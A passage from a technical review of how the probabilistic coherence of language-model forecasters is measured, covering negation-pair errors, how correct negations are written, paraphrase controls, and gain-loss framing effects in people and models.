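Most of these scores measure how far the forecasts are from the nearest coherent set, but they define distance differently. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines incoherence as the smallest loss, under a chosen loss function, of any coherent set relative to the stated beliefs. It proves that, for a suitable loss function, exactly one coherent set has this smallest loss. The log-market score is also a distance to the nearest coherent set. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) gives the standard result that a trader's greatest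 guaranteed profit equals a particular distance, the Bregman divergence, from the market's prices to the nearest coherent ones. The form of this distance depends on the market's scoring rule.

The extra weight on forecasts near 0 and 1 therefore comes from the logarithm, not the idea of a market. If the market maker paid traders according to the Brier score, the guaranteed profit on a negation pair would normally be half the squared gap. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 would then score 0.005, as would the pair 0.89 and 0.01. A tester who plans to judge accuracy by the Brier score might prefer this version, because it would treat errors in the same way as the accuracy measure.

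### Thresholds

A forecaster whose answers vary slightly from run to run will not satisfy an equation exactly. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on another, which is no reason to discard the model. A tester who counts violations therefore has to decide how large an error must be to count as one.

A set of answers counts as a failure if its log-market score is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving the Democratic and Republican candidates a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. For the frequentist score, the threshold is 2.58/√400, or 0.129. This sets n at 400 simulations and allows 2.58 standard deviations, which would cover 99% of random errors. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.59 for a question and its negation add up to 1.09 and just pass with a score of 0.128, while 0.05 and 0.99 fail even though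 they add up to only 1.04.

The value 400 is a convention. Paleka and colleagues say it is not an estimate of how much any real model's answers vary, so a failure does not show that the contradiction is more than noise. Suppose a model's answers are coherent on average but each varies independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of a negation pair then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and roughly 16% of pairs will have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1 or more.

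Andrews and Sarkar can use a much finer scale because they ask for forecasts to four decimal places. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 0.00005, so it can add no more than that to the profit per unit stake. But the share of failures still depends heavily on the threshold. For gpt-oss-120b, 48 of the 100 stock-days had a profit of at least 0.001, 15 had at least 0.005, and 6 had at least 0.01. This profit and the log-market score are also on different scales. For a negation pair with forecasts near 0.5, a profit of 0.01 per unit stake corresponds to a gap of 0.02, while a log-market score of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 0.1.

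Average scores avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but noise raises them too, because errors in either direction count as positive. The model with a standard deviation of 0.05 would have an average negation gap of nearly 0.06 even if its underlying forecasts were consistent. Researchers can measure this noise by asking the identical question several times, as Fluri and colleagues did when testing paraphrases. *Beyond Calibration* includes such a control, and another for double negation.

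## An event and its negation

A negation gap counts against the forecaster only if the second question is a true negation, which resolves "yes" exactly when the original resolves "no". It is easy to write a faulty negation in ordinary English.

### Writing a correct negation

One of Paleka and colleagues' news questions concerned a 2024 outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, in Boar's Head deli meat. It asked whether officials would confirm more than 5 deaths by the end of August. A correct negation asks whether confirmed deaths will still be at 5 or fewer when August ends. The rules for resolving the question must be negated too. The original requires at least two reputable news outlets to report the official count, so the negation must resolve "yes" if officials confirm a sixth death but only one outlet reports it.

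Another of their questions is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before 2028. The correct negation is whether Australia will go without such a run in that period. A careless writer might instead ask whether growth will be below 3% for three consecutive years, but both that question and the original resolve "no" if growth is 3.5%, then 2%, then 3.5%. A forecaster could sensibly give 0.02 to the original and 0.70 to the faulty negation. The two probabilities would sum to 0.28 less than 1 without contradicting each other.

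When a question uses a threshold, the question and its negation must cover every outcome without overlapping. Fluri and colleagues' pair about women in the US Senate, "over half" and "half or less", does this. If the question is whether British growth will exceed 0.6%, the negation is "0.6% or less". "Below 0.6%" would leave out growth of exactly 0.6%, and such ties are common because statisticians publish growth to one decimal place. If a forecaster gives 0.3 to growth above 0.6%, 0.2 to exactly 0.6% and 0.5 to anything lower, the probabilities for "above 0.6%" and "below 0.6%" sum to 0.8 rather than 1.

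Deadlines cause a similar problem. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 1, 2028. The negation must be whether Switzerland will hold no such referendum before that date, counting from the same starting date as the original. "Will Switzerland hold the referendum after that date?" is not the negation, because Switzerland may never hold one.

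Many forecasting questions, including Paleka and colleagues' question about a Russian Moon landing, have a clause that resolves them "no" if the outcome is unclear. If the negation copies the clause, an unclear outcome makes both questions resolve "no", and the correct probabilities sum to 1 minus the chance of an unclear outcome. If that chance is 5%, a perfect forecaster's probabilities will sum to 0.95, a gap of 0.05. To avoid this, the negation should resolve "yes" if the outcome is unclear.

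Some questions end without an answer, either because the forecasting site cancels them or because they are conditional and the condition fails. A question and its negation must be void in the same circumstances. For example, one question asked whether the space industry's annual revenue would exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, given that the Democrats won the House of Representatives in 2026. Its negation asks whether revenue will be $1 trillion or less, given the same Democratic win. Reversing the condition doesn't produce a negation, because a forecaster can consistently give revenue above $1 trillion a 10% chance whoever wins the House.

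Negating a base question does not remove a contradiction within it. The question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest first describes a successful season as one that meets or exceeds the five-year average, then defines success as production at least 5% above that average. If production is 3% above the average, a reader could resolve the question either way. One model call might use the first definition and another the second.

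The resolution criteria matter more than the title if the forecaster is told to follow them. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the criteria override the question text if the two conflict. Reversing only the title would have led a model that followed this instruction to give the original event's probability again.

Double negatives are best avoided. If the original question is "Will the Democrats fail to win a majority?", the clearest negation is "Will the Democrats win a majority?", not "Will the Democrats not fail to win a majority?" *Beyond Calibration* used medical questions whose possible answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe", and renamed these "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking "Is the label not no?"

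A negative question can also be leading. Someone who asks "Isn't it going to rain?" usually expects rain, and "yes" means that it will rain. A model that answers 0.8 may therefore be giving the probability of rain when the tester wanted the probability of no rain. Li, He and Li avoided this ambiguity by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?" A forecasting question can avoid it with wording such as "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars?"

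### How people judge an event and its complement

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, treats a probability judgment as a comparison of evidence. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence a person finds for A, and s(B) the strength for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The judged probability of B is s(B) divided by the same sum, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If the evidence for A seems three times as strong as the evidence for B, they are 0.75 and 0.25. The theory predicts only that the judged probabilities of two complementary events will add up to 1, which can hold even if the person misjudges the evidence badly.

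Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, summarise experiments showing that people's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to nearly 1 when the question states the negation explicitly and the task is easy to understand. The supporting studies include work by Tversky and Koehler and a 1993 comparison of numerical and verbal probabilities by Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick.

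The psychologists Fintan Costello and Paul Watts reach the same prediction from a different model, in which people have coherent probabilities but report them with random errors. Suppose a person estimates a probability by recalling cases, and misreads each case with probability d. An event with probability q then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2d)q + d, and its negation gets (1 − 2d)(1 − q) + d. These averages sum to 1 because the errors move both towards 0.5 by the same amount, one up and the other down. For example, if q is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the averages are 0.74 and 0.26.

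Macchi, Osherson and Krantz described an exception in 1999: "superadditive" judgments, in which the probabilities people assign to complementary events sum to less than 1. Support theory's formula cannot produce this result, because its two fractions always sum to 1. Such judgments could occur if people judged each claim only by the evidence in its favour and knew little about either.

A larger exception comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who questioned 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities, including the chance that Donald Trump would win a particular state and the chance that Joe Biden would win it. They answered these single-state questions in one block, yet the average gap was 0.248 among the 553 people whose answers Imannezhad and colleagues used.

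This is weaker evidence against support theory than it seems. The figure is an average of absolute gaps, so it could be this large even if the average sum were exactly 1. The questions also named the rival candidate and never used the word "not", so participants had to work out that the two events were complementary.

### Results for forecasting models

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that language models of the time often ignored negation, completing a sentence and its negated version in much the same way. By 2023, GPT-4 handled the word "not" correctly in Fluri and colleagues' tests.

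Paleka and colleagues used longer questions than Fluri's team, with full resolution rules, and a stricter threshold. They counted a pair as a failure if its log-market score was above 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, failed on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites, with an average score of 0.07, and on 52% of those from news articles, with an average of 0.08. A model that gave a probability of 0.63 to both an event and its negation would score 0.07.

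The extra reasoning evidently did not make o1-mini coherent. On the news questions, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini failed less often (43%) and had an average score of 0.036, less than half o1-mini's. GPT-4o, which reasoned in writing, failed on 49% of pairs about events up to 2028.

The prompt may have contributed to o1-mini's errors. It correctly called for a large number if "yes" was likely, but then added that if it is "unlikely the question resolves NO, the probability should be small". This is backwards, since a question that is unlikely to resolve "no" is likely to resolve "yes". Every model that Paleka and colleagues asked to reason in writing received this sentence, though it probably did not affect most of them.

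Random variation in o1-mini's answers could explain some of the failures, but it would have to be large to produce a failure rate of 58%. If the forecasts were coherent on average and near 0.5, each would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 between runs. The model also failed the Paraphrase check about as often (56% and 53%), so the problem was probably not specific to negation.

GPT-5 did far better in Imannezhad and colleagues' study, with an average gap of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people. In November 2025, they asked the model Huang's election questions. For each of the 553 participants, they told it to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and home state, and as if the election had not yet happened.

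Knowledge of the election result doesn't explain the negation gaps. GPT-5 rated Trump about 10 percentage points more likely than Biden to win Georgia, although Biden won the state. The researchers also ran 100 of the simulated participants on a version about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, and found no detectable change in the gaps.

A better explanation is that GPT-5 had access to its earlier answers. The researchers kept the last seven questions and answers in its context, to imitate human short-term memory. The six single-state questions, two for each of three states, came first. Whenever GPT-5 estimated one candidate's chance in a state after estimating the rival's, the earlier number was therefore still in its context, and it only had to subtract that number from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that coherence should not depend much on memory,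 but they did not vary how many earlier questions and answers they kept. The questions also contained no negation. The study shows that GPT-5 can treat two rival candidates' chances as complementary and keep its numbers consistent within a conversation. It does not test whether its answers would be consistent across separate sessions.

Yuan and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.1 in separate sessions, with web search. Its mean squared negation error was 0.047. The square root, about 0.22, is a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors. By this measure, GPT-5.1 with search was much less coherent than one would expect from the GPT-5 result.

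The average of 0.047 gives equal weight to the prediction-market questions and the much larger set of dataset questions. The score was 0.077 on the market questions, which implies about 0.016 on the dataset questions. These scores correspond to typical misses of 0.28 and 0.13. If every question counted equally, the overall typical miss would be about 0.16.

The two GPT results are hard to compare directly. GPT-5 answered short questions about a familiar election and could see its earlier answers, while GPT-5.1 searched for news separately for each question in a pair and had to interpret detailed rules. The second test is closer to how people use forecasting systems, so its result is the better guide to what they can expect.

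### The 480-pair study

*Beyond Calibration* (September 2026) examines negation errors in more detail. It is about labels for texts rather than future events, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often forecasts contradict each other. But every question about a text relies on the same evidence, which makes the effect of the wording easier to isolate.

The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. In 100 of them, the model read two statements and judged whether the first made the second definitely true ("entailment"), made it definitely false ("contradiction") or left it open ("neutral"). The other 60 gave a medical research question with passages from a study, and asked whether the evidence supported "yes", supported "no" or was inconclusive. For each label X, the researchers asked whether the item's label was X and whether it was not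 X, which made 480 negation pairs. They also asked whether it was either of the other two labels, which means the same as "not X" without using the word "not".

The researchers compared two systems, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text. Qwen is an ordinary language model from Alibaba, which they ran without its reasoning mode. The Qwen results below use its first-token probability, which comes from the weight the model puts on "yes" and "no" as its next word. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers instead, its average gap fell to 0.122 and it leaned towards "yes".

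| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average negation gap | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Average sum of a pair | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% |
| Both probabilities above 0.5 | 31 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Both probabilities below 0.5 | 1 pair | 196 pairs |

Qwen gave both a statement and its negation a probability below 0.5 in 196 of the 480 pairs. In those pairs, a program that used 0.5 as its cutoff would have concluded that the label was neither X nor something other than X. Jev erred in the opposite direction, with probabilities that added up to more than 1, but its errors were usually much smaller.

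The researchers sent every Jev question twice to measure repeat noise, the variation in a model's answers to an identical question. A coherent system with the same amount of noise would have had an average gap of 0.013. Jev's was about five times larger, so noise did not explain most of its incoherence. Sending all ten questions about an item in a single request did not change the gap. GPT-5's sums, by contrast, were nearly perfect within a conversation, although Jev may not use its answer to one question when it answers the next.

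The systems also differed in the probabilities at which their gaps were largest. Jev's average gap was 0.142 when its probability for X was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Part of this drop is automatic, because two probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for a gap, but the drop remained when the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1.

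Qwen showed no such pattern, with a gap of 0.296 in its least confident group and 0.272 in its most confident. In many of its confident failures, Qwen gave a probability near 0 to "the label is X" and well below 1 to "the label is not X". For the label "entailment", its answers averaged 0.11 and 0.42. On the items with two statements, each labelled by 100 people, Qwen's gaps tended to be larger when those people disagreed more (a correlation of 0.45). For Jev, the correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

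Greater confidence does not explain Jev's advantage over Qwen. On 253 pairs where the two systems gave X nearly the same probability, Jev's average gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257.

### Why the probabilities fail to sum to 1

A negation gap can have several causes, which affect the sum of the two probabilities differently. If a model is biased towards "yes" and adds 0.1 to every probability, each pair sums to 1.2, whether the event is likely or not. If a model overlooks the word "not", it gives both questions the same probability p, so the pair sums to 2p, which is below 1 for unlikely events and above 1 for likely ones. A model may also misjudge complementary events regardless of how the question is worded.

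The 480-pair study can separate these faults because exactly one of three labels applies to each item. Coherent probabilities for "the label is X" must therefore average 1/3 over the three labels, and those for "the label is not X" must average 2/3, whichever label is correct.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 |
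| Is it either of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 |

Qwen leaned towards "no" on all three questions, but the shortfall was larger for the complements. The word "not" cannot be the main cause, because the "either" question, which doesn't use it, did about as badly. The gap was 0.343 for the "either" question and 0.293 for the one with "not". However, in about 30% of the "either" cases Qwen put less than 80% of its weight on "yes" and "no" together, which makes those results less reliable. Without these cases the "either" gap was 0.278.

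Double negatives don't explain the gaps either. If Qwen had misread "not contradiction" or "not negative", those labels should have had the largest gaps, but they had the smallest, 0.105 and 0.114, compared with 0.477 for "entailment". The evidence suggests that Qwen generally leans towards "no" and also has difficulty affirming complements.

Jev's errors are harder to interpret. Its average for "the label is X" is 0.047 too high, while its average for "not X" is nearly right, so Li, He and Li attribute most of the gap to the positive question. Costello and Watts's model of noisy judgment suggests another explanation. It predicts that answers to the positive question and the "either" question will be too close to 0.5 by the same amount, as Jev's almost are. These errors cancel when the two answers are added, and the average sum was 1.004. On this reading, the unexpected result is that answers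 to the "not" question aren't pulled towards 0.5 in the same way, and the word "not" itself contributes to the gap. The averages alone can't show which explanation is right.

The size of Jev's errors also depends on the task. *Beyond Calibration* cites a separate test on sorting texts by topic, in which Jev's negation gap was 0.016, no larger than the change from rewording a question. Li, He and Li did not reword their positive questions, so they cannot tell how much of the 0.064 comes from negation. Answers to the two descriptions of the complement, "not X" and "either of the other two", differed by 0.060 on average, which suggests that sensitivity to wording could account for much of the 0.064.

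Research on the meanings of probability words provides some further evidence about negative wording. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models what percentage each of eleven expressions stood for, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their percentages would sum to 100. They summed to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. "Probable" and "improbable" summed to 84 for people and 91 for the models.

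These sums do not show which word in a pair has the wrong number. Petridis and colleagues found that the models gave higher numbers than people did to both positive and negative words. The excess was about 2 percentage points larger for negative words, but this difference was borderline statistically significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. A model that calls an event "unlikely" in its reasoning before writing a number could therefore introduce a small error, but hardly one as large as 0.22.

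Variation between runs was probably a larger factor for GPT-5.1 with search. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten independent runs of the forecaster, which cut their combined score for complements and partitions by 42%. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the squared error caused by random variation and leaves any consistent error unchanged. The 42% reduction implies that a little under half of the original score came from random variation, including differences in what each search found. The rest persisted across runs, so the system consistently gave some events and their complements incompatible probabilities.

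The published scores do not show the cause of that persistent error, because they do not record whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 1. Testers could learn more by reporting the average sum separately for likely and unlikely events. They could also ask for the complement in two ways, as Li, He and Li did. In the listeria example, "Will the number of confirmed deaths be 5 or fewer?" and "Will the number of confirmed deaths not exceed 5?" describe the same outcome, but only the second contains "not".

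## The same event in different words

In the listeria example, a death count of "5 or fewer" and one that does "not exceed 5" are the same event, so a forecaster should give both questions the same probability. Researchers call this kind of difference "framing", but they also use the word for differences where forecasts must meet other requirements.

A neutral paraphrase changes the words but not the event, the deadline or the tone. A change of emphasis keeps the same facts but draws attention to one side of them, such as gains rather than losses, or change rather than the status quo. An irrelevant remark adds something to the prompt that has no bearing on the question.

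| Change | Example | Rule for the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | "Will the central bank cut its interest rate in March?" and "Will March bring a cut in the central bank's interest rate?" | They are equal |
| Emphasis in the background | "The drug worked for 60% of patients" and "The drug failed for 40% of patients", each followed by the same question about its approval | They are equal |
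| Emphasis in the question | "Will the minister stay in office all year?" and "Will the minister leave office this year?" | They sum to 1 |
| Irrelevant remark | The same question with and without "I had coffee this morning" | They are equal |

The two questions about the minister are a negation pair, although neither contains the word "not".

If a remark turns out to be slightly relevant, the forecast can change, but all the forecasts made after the remark must still be consistent with each other. For example, if a model gives a share a 0.50 probability of rising and lowers it to 0.45 after reading an investor's worried comment, the probability that the share won't rise must go up to 0.55.

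### Framing effects in people

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. For one group of 152, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

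A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people were certain to die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 22%, 50 percentage points fewer than in the first group. To explain the difference, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they think about gains but accept it when they think about losses.

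Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) summarise some of the later research in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. A 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger found that the effect is reliable but that its size depends on the task's design. In 2014, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger recorded which information people looked up in the disease problem. People searched the same way under both wordings, even when the wording changed their choices.

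Levin, Schneider and Gaeth divided framing effects into three types in 1998:

- Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a gamble as gains or losses, as in the disease problem.
- Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively. People rate minced beef more highly if the label says "75% lean" than if it says "25% fat".
- Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it, for example in a leaflet about cancer screening.

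Attribute framing is the closest to forecasting, because a forecaster often has to judge an event from a description of the evidence. A risky-choice problem states the probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them. A person can believe the same probabilities under both wordings and still choose differently because they dislike losses. Most people's probabilities for an event and its explicit negation sum to nearly 1, so an effect on choices is weak evidence of an effect on forecasts.

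### What the choice of words can reveal

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie objected in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give the listener different information, because speakers do not pick their words at random. In one experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to pick out the "half-empty" cup. They tended to choose the one that had been full. So someone who hears that a cup is half empty can reasonably guess that it used to be fuller. On this view, some framing effects are sensible inferences about what the speaker knows or expects.

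The objection applies to forecasting questions too. People seldom ask whether a minister will leave office unless there has been talk of it, so a forecaster who knows nothing else might treat the question as evidence that the minister will leave.

This could even justify a negation gap. Suppose a forecaster who had not seen the wording would give the minister a 0.5 chance of leaving. If asked whether the minister will leave, the forecaster treats the wording as evidence of leaving and answers 0.6. If asked whether the minister will stay, the forecaster answers 0.6 again, for the same reason. The two forecasts sum to 1.2, yet each may be a correct inference from the question as asked. For both to be correct, question writers would have to use the "leave" version 60% of the time when the minister is going to leave and 40% of the time when the minister is going to stay.

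A question's wording can convey only what its writer knows about the outcome, and few writers know much. The wording adds little once the forecaster has read the news and the resolution rules. In Andrews and Sarkar's test it adds nothing, because a fixed template produces every question about the unnamed shares. A language model given a single question has no way to detect the template, so the wording could still seem to justify a different forecast. The tester can remove that justification by stating in the prompt that the wording was picked at random.

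The two wordings also can't justify shifts in the same direction. A forecaster who would give an event a probability of 0.5 without a hint cannot be right to give it more than 0.5 under both wordings, because the wordings can't both be evidence that the event will happen.

Brier scores are another way to check whether the question writers' wording carries information. If it does, a forecaster who uses that wording should score better on the original questions than on reversed versions of them.

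Models' answers also follow a question's wording when the wording carries no information about the answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of simple word problems about two people, for example about the time each spends on home maintenance. Six models were asked whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. The answer depends only on the numbers, so the phrasing of the question should make no difference.

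The researchers measured how often a model chose a given answer when that answer was wrong. With a neutral question, the rate of wrong "more" answers ranged from 26% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for a small Qwen model. Putting "more" in the prompt raised this rate for most models, and "less" had the corresponding effect. The rate of wrong "equal" answers was negligible with the neutral question but rose as high as 94% when the prompt included "equal".

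In these tests the models had to answer in one word, without working through the sums. They made fewer errors when they wrote out their reasoning first. The models are also old now. But many forecasting questions ask whether a number will be more or less than a threshold, and the information objection doesn't justify a forecaster's bias towards whichever word the question contains.

Sensitivity to framing can also be useful. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) describes a method that measures slant in news coverage by how far the text moves a model's probabilities. For this purpose, the model has to reflect what the text implies but doesn't have to forecast well. A user who wants to forecast the event itself needs a model that discounts the slant.

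### Why a negation test needs paraphrases

OpenAI's o1-mini failed Paleka and colleagues' Paraphrase check on 56% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 53% of those from news articles. Its failure rates on the Negation check were similar, at 58% and 52%. By the frequentist score, both checks had the same failure rates, 61% for forecasting sites and 56% for news articles.

o1-mini's errors were also similar in size. Its average log-market scores were 0.07 and 0.06 for paraphrases and 0.07 and 0.08 for negations, so rewording a question made its forecasts about as inconsistent as negating it did.

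A negated question differs from the original in both logic and wording. If a model's answers move just as far when only the wording changes, its negation gap is not evidence that it has trouble with negation. The tester therefore needs to ask the original question, a paraphrase and the negation, and should also repeat the original unchanged to measure the repeat noise.

To separate the causes, suppose each wording adds an independent random error to the forecast, with mean zero and variance v. The squared difference between two paraphrases then averages 2v, and so does the squared miss of a negation pair if the model handles negation perfectly. Any excess over the paraphrase figure comes from something that affects the original and its negation differently.

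Yuan and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.1's mean squared negation error of 0.047 comes from the wording. Errors with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each forecast would produce all of that negation error even if the model never misunderstood a negation.

The paraphrase control does not detect a bias towards "yes", because the bias raises the forecasts for both paraphrases equally and cancels out of their difference. To detect it, the tester still needs the sum of the two forecasts in each negation pair, averaged across pairs.

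*Beyond Calibration* also has no paraphrase control, but it describes each complement in two ways, as "not X" and as "either of the other two". Jev's answers to the two versions differed by almost as much as its negation gap. Qwen's differed by 0.106, about a third of its gap of 0.293. Wording could therefore explain most of Jev's gap but not most of Qwen's. However, the "either" version isn't a neutral paraphrase, because it names the parts of the event.

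*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of variation, using questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics. A legal question might be "Is this a courts question?", with the variants "This is a courts question, correct?" and "This is a courts question, right?", and each wording has a negated form. Other versions name a wrong category or add a leading reason for choosing a category. The 756 cases produced 54,756 questions for nine open models.

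Kim and colleagues found that models could have high average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a case correctly. But each yes-or-no case has at least 54 versions, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 54 correctly in only about 6% of cases. An all-or-nothing score therefore can't separate framing effects from scattered mistakes.

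In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much a paraphrase baseline can change the conclusion. They gave three small open models decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting obligations. They then rewrote the scenarios to appeal to particular values, to describe the options' consequences as short-term or long-term, or to make an option more vivid. The table gives the range across the three models.

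| Rewriting | Decisions that changed | Decisions that changed after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid wording | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid wording changed up to 17% of the decisions, but this was no more than an ordinary paraphrase changed, as the last column shows. The appeal to values changed roughly twice as many as a paraphrase did. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Hwang and colleagues wrote the appeal to favor the option that the model had previously rejected, while a paraphrase favors neither option. Some of the rewritten scenarios may also have altered the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably judge the two differently.

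### Gain and loss wording in models

Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models four scenarios similar to the disease problem, involving an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage to equipment and a wildfire. The safe option kept a third of what was at risk, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. The models answered without a reasoning step and made 11,519 choices.

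In some runs the models could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options. The table gives the percentage of safe choices without cards, and the gap in percentage points between gain and loss wording. The researchers calculated the gaps from unrounded percentages.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
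|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Four of the six gaps without cards were larger than the 50-point gap in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The gap usually shrank with cards, although GPT-4o-mini's was larger with four cards than with none. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, which gave the models a reason to choose the safe one whatever the wording. The format of the prompt also changed when cards became available. The smaller gaps therefore don't show that information in itself reduces framing effects.

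In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between simple gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. They asked each model ten times in every condition. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, and switching between gains and losses had little effect on them. These included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The switch strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than it affected people. In pairs of related open models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for most of the difference.

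This result doesn't establish that reasoning models resist framing in general. Ge and colleagues' consistency score is highest when a model reverses its choice between the gain and loss versions. Reversing is right if the same gamble is changed from winnings to losses, because the option with the larger average gain then has the larger average loss. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, whereas the two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcome. A model can also choose between the gambles by calculating their averages, but in the disease problem both programmes save 200 people on average.

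Reasoning models did change their answers when the task was to give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone is considering a risky step involving healthcare, finance, careers or legal rights. Each prompt gave either the probability of success (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the equivalent probability of failure. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

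The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of comparisons, and the other changes were to or from "uncertain". Loss wording mostly made the recommendation more negative. It turned "uncertain" into "no" in 1,301 cases and "yes" into "uncertain" in 681, together 92% of the changes.

The wording affected GPT-4o-mini most, changing its answers in 63% of comparisons, compared with about 33% each for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice was therefore unsteady, although the model was steady on Ge and colleagues' gambles. One likely reason is that no calculation can set the boundary between "uncertain" and "no", so the wording has more influence on borderline cases.

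Zhang and colleagues also checked that random variation wasn't causing the changes. In a smaller test with conversational wording, the models' answers differed much more often between the two wordings than between repeats of the same one. Converting the probability to a standard form before the model answered cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. The way the probability was written evidently affected how the models used it.

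Other studies found large effects on other kinds of answer. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two logically equivalent voting scenarios across 82 models. Option B made up 4.3% of responses when the prompt emphasised the risk to the individual and 68.8% when it emphasised cooperation. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight models on questions about social stereotypes and measured about twice as much bias under negative wording as under positive. In a separate test of prompts that invite harmful answers, all eight models did worse under positive wording. A tester therefore can't assume that negative wording always shifts answers in the same direction.

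These gain, loss and emphasis studies all measured choices, advice or social bias rather than forecasts. Zhang and colleagues' prompts included the probability, so a model asked for it would only have had to copy it or subtract it from 100%. The results are a reason to suspect that forecasts shift too, but they don't show whether they do or by how much.

The closest work on real forecasting questions changed the instructions but not the description of the event. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared direct questions with prompts that put the prediction inside a fictional narrative. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 when asked directly. With narrative prompts, the best models did only about as well as the previous generation did with direct prompts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) also varied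 the instructions and kept the question the same. A fictional narrative gives the model a different task, so a worse score doesn't show that describing an event as a gain or a loss distorts forecasts.

This would be easy to test directly. For example, a tester could ask whether a company will keep its operating licence until the end of 2027 and, in a separate session, whether it will lose the licence by then. The tester would also ask a neutral paraphrase and an exact repeat of each question. The emphasis on keeping or losing has an effect of its own if the two probabilities add up to a total further from 1 than ordinary negation pairs do, and if that gap is also larger than the difference between paraphrases. With questions that have since resolved, the tester could also see which wording gives the better Brier score.

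### Irrelevant remarks

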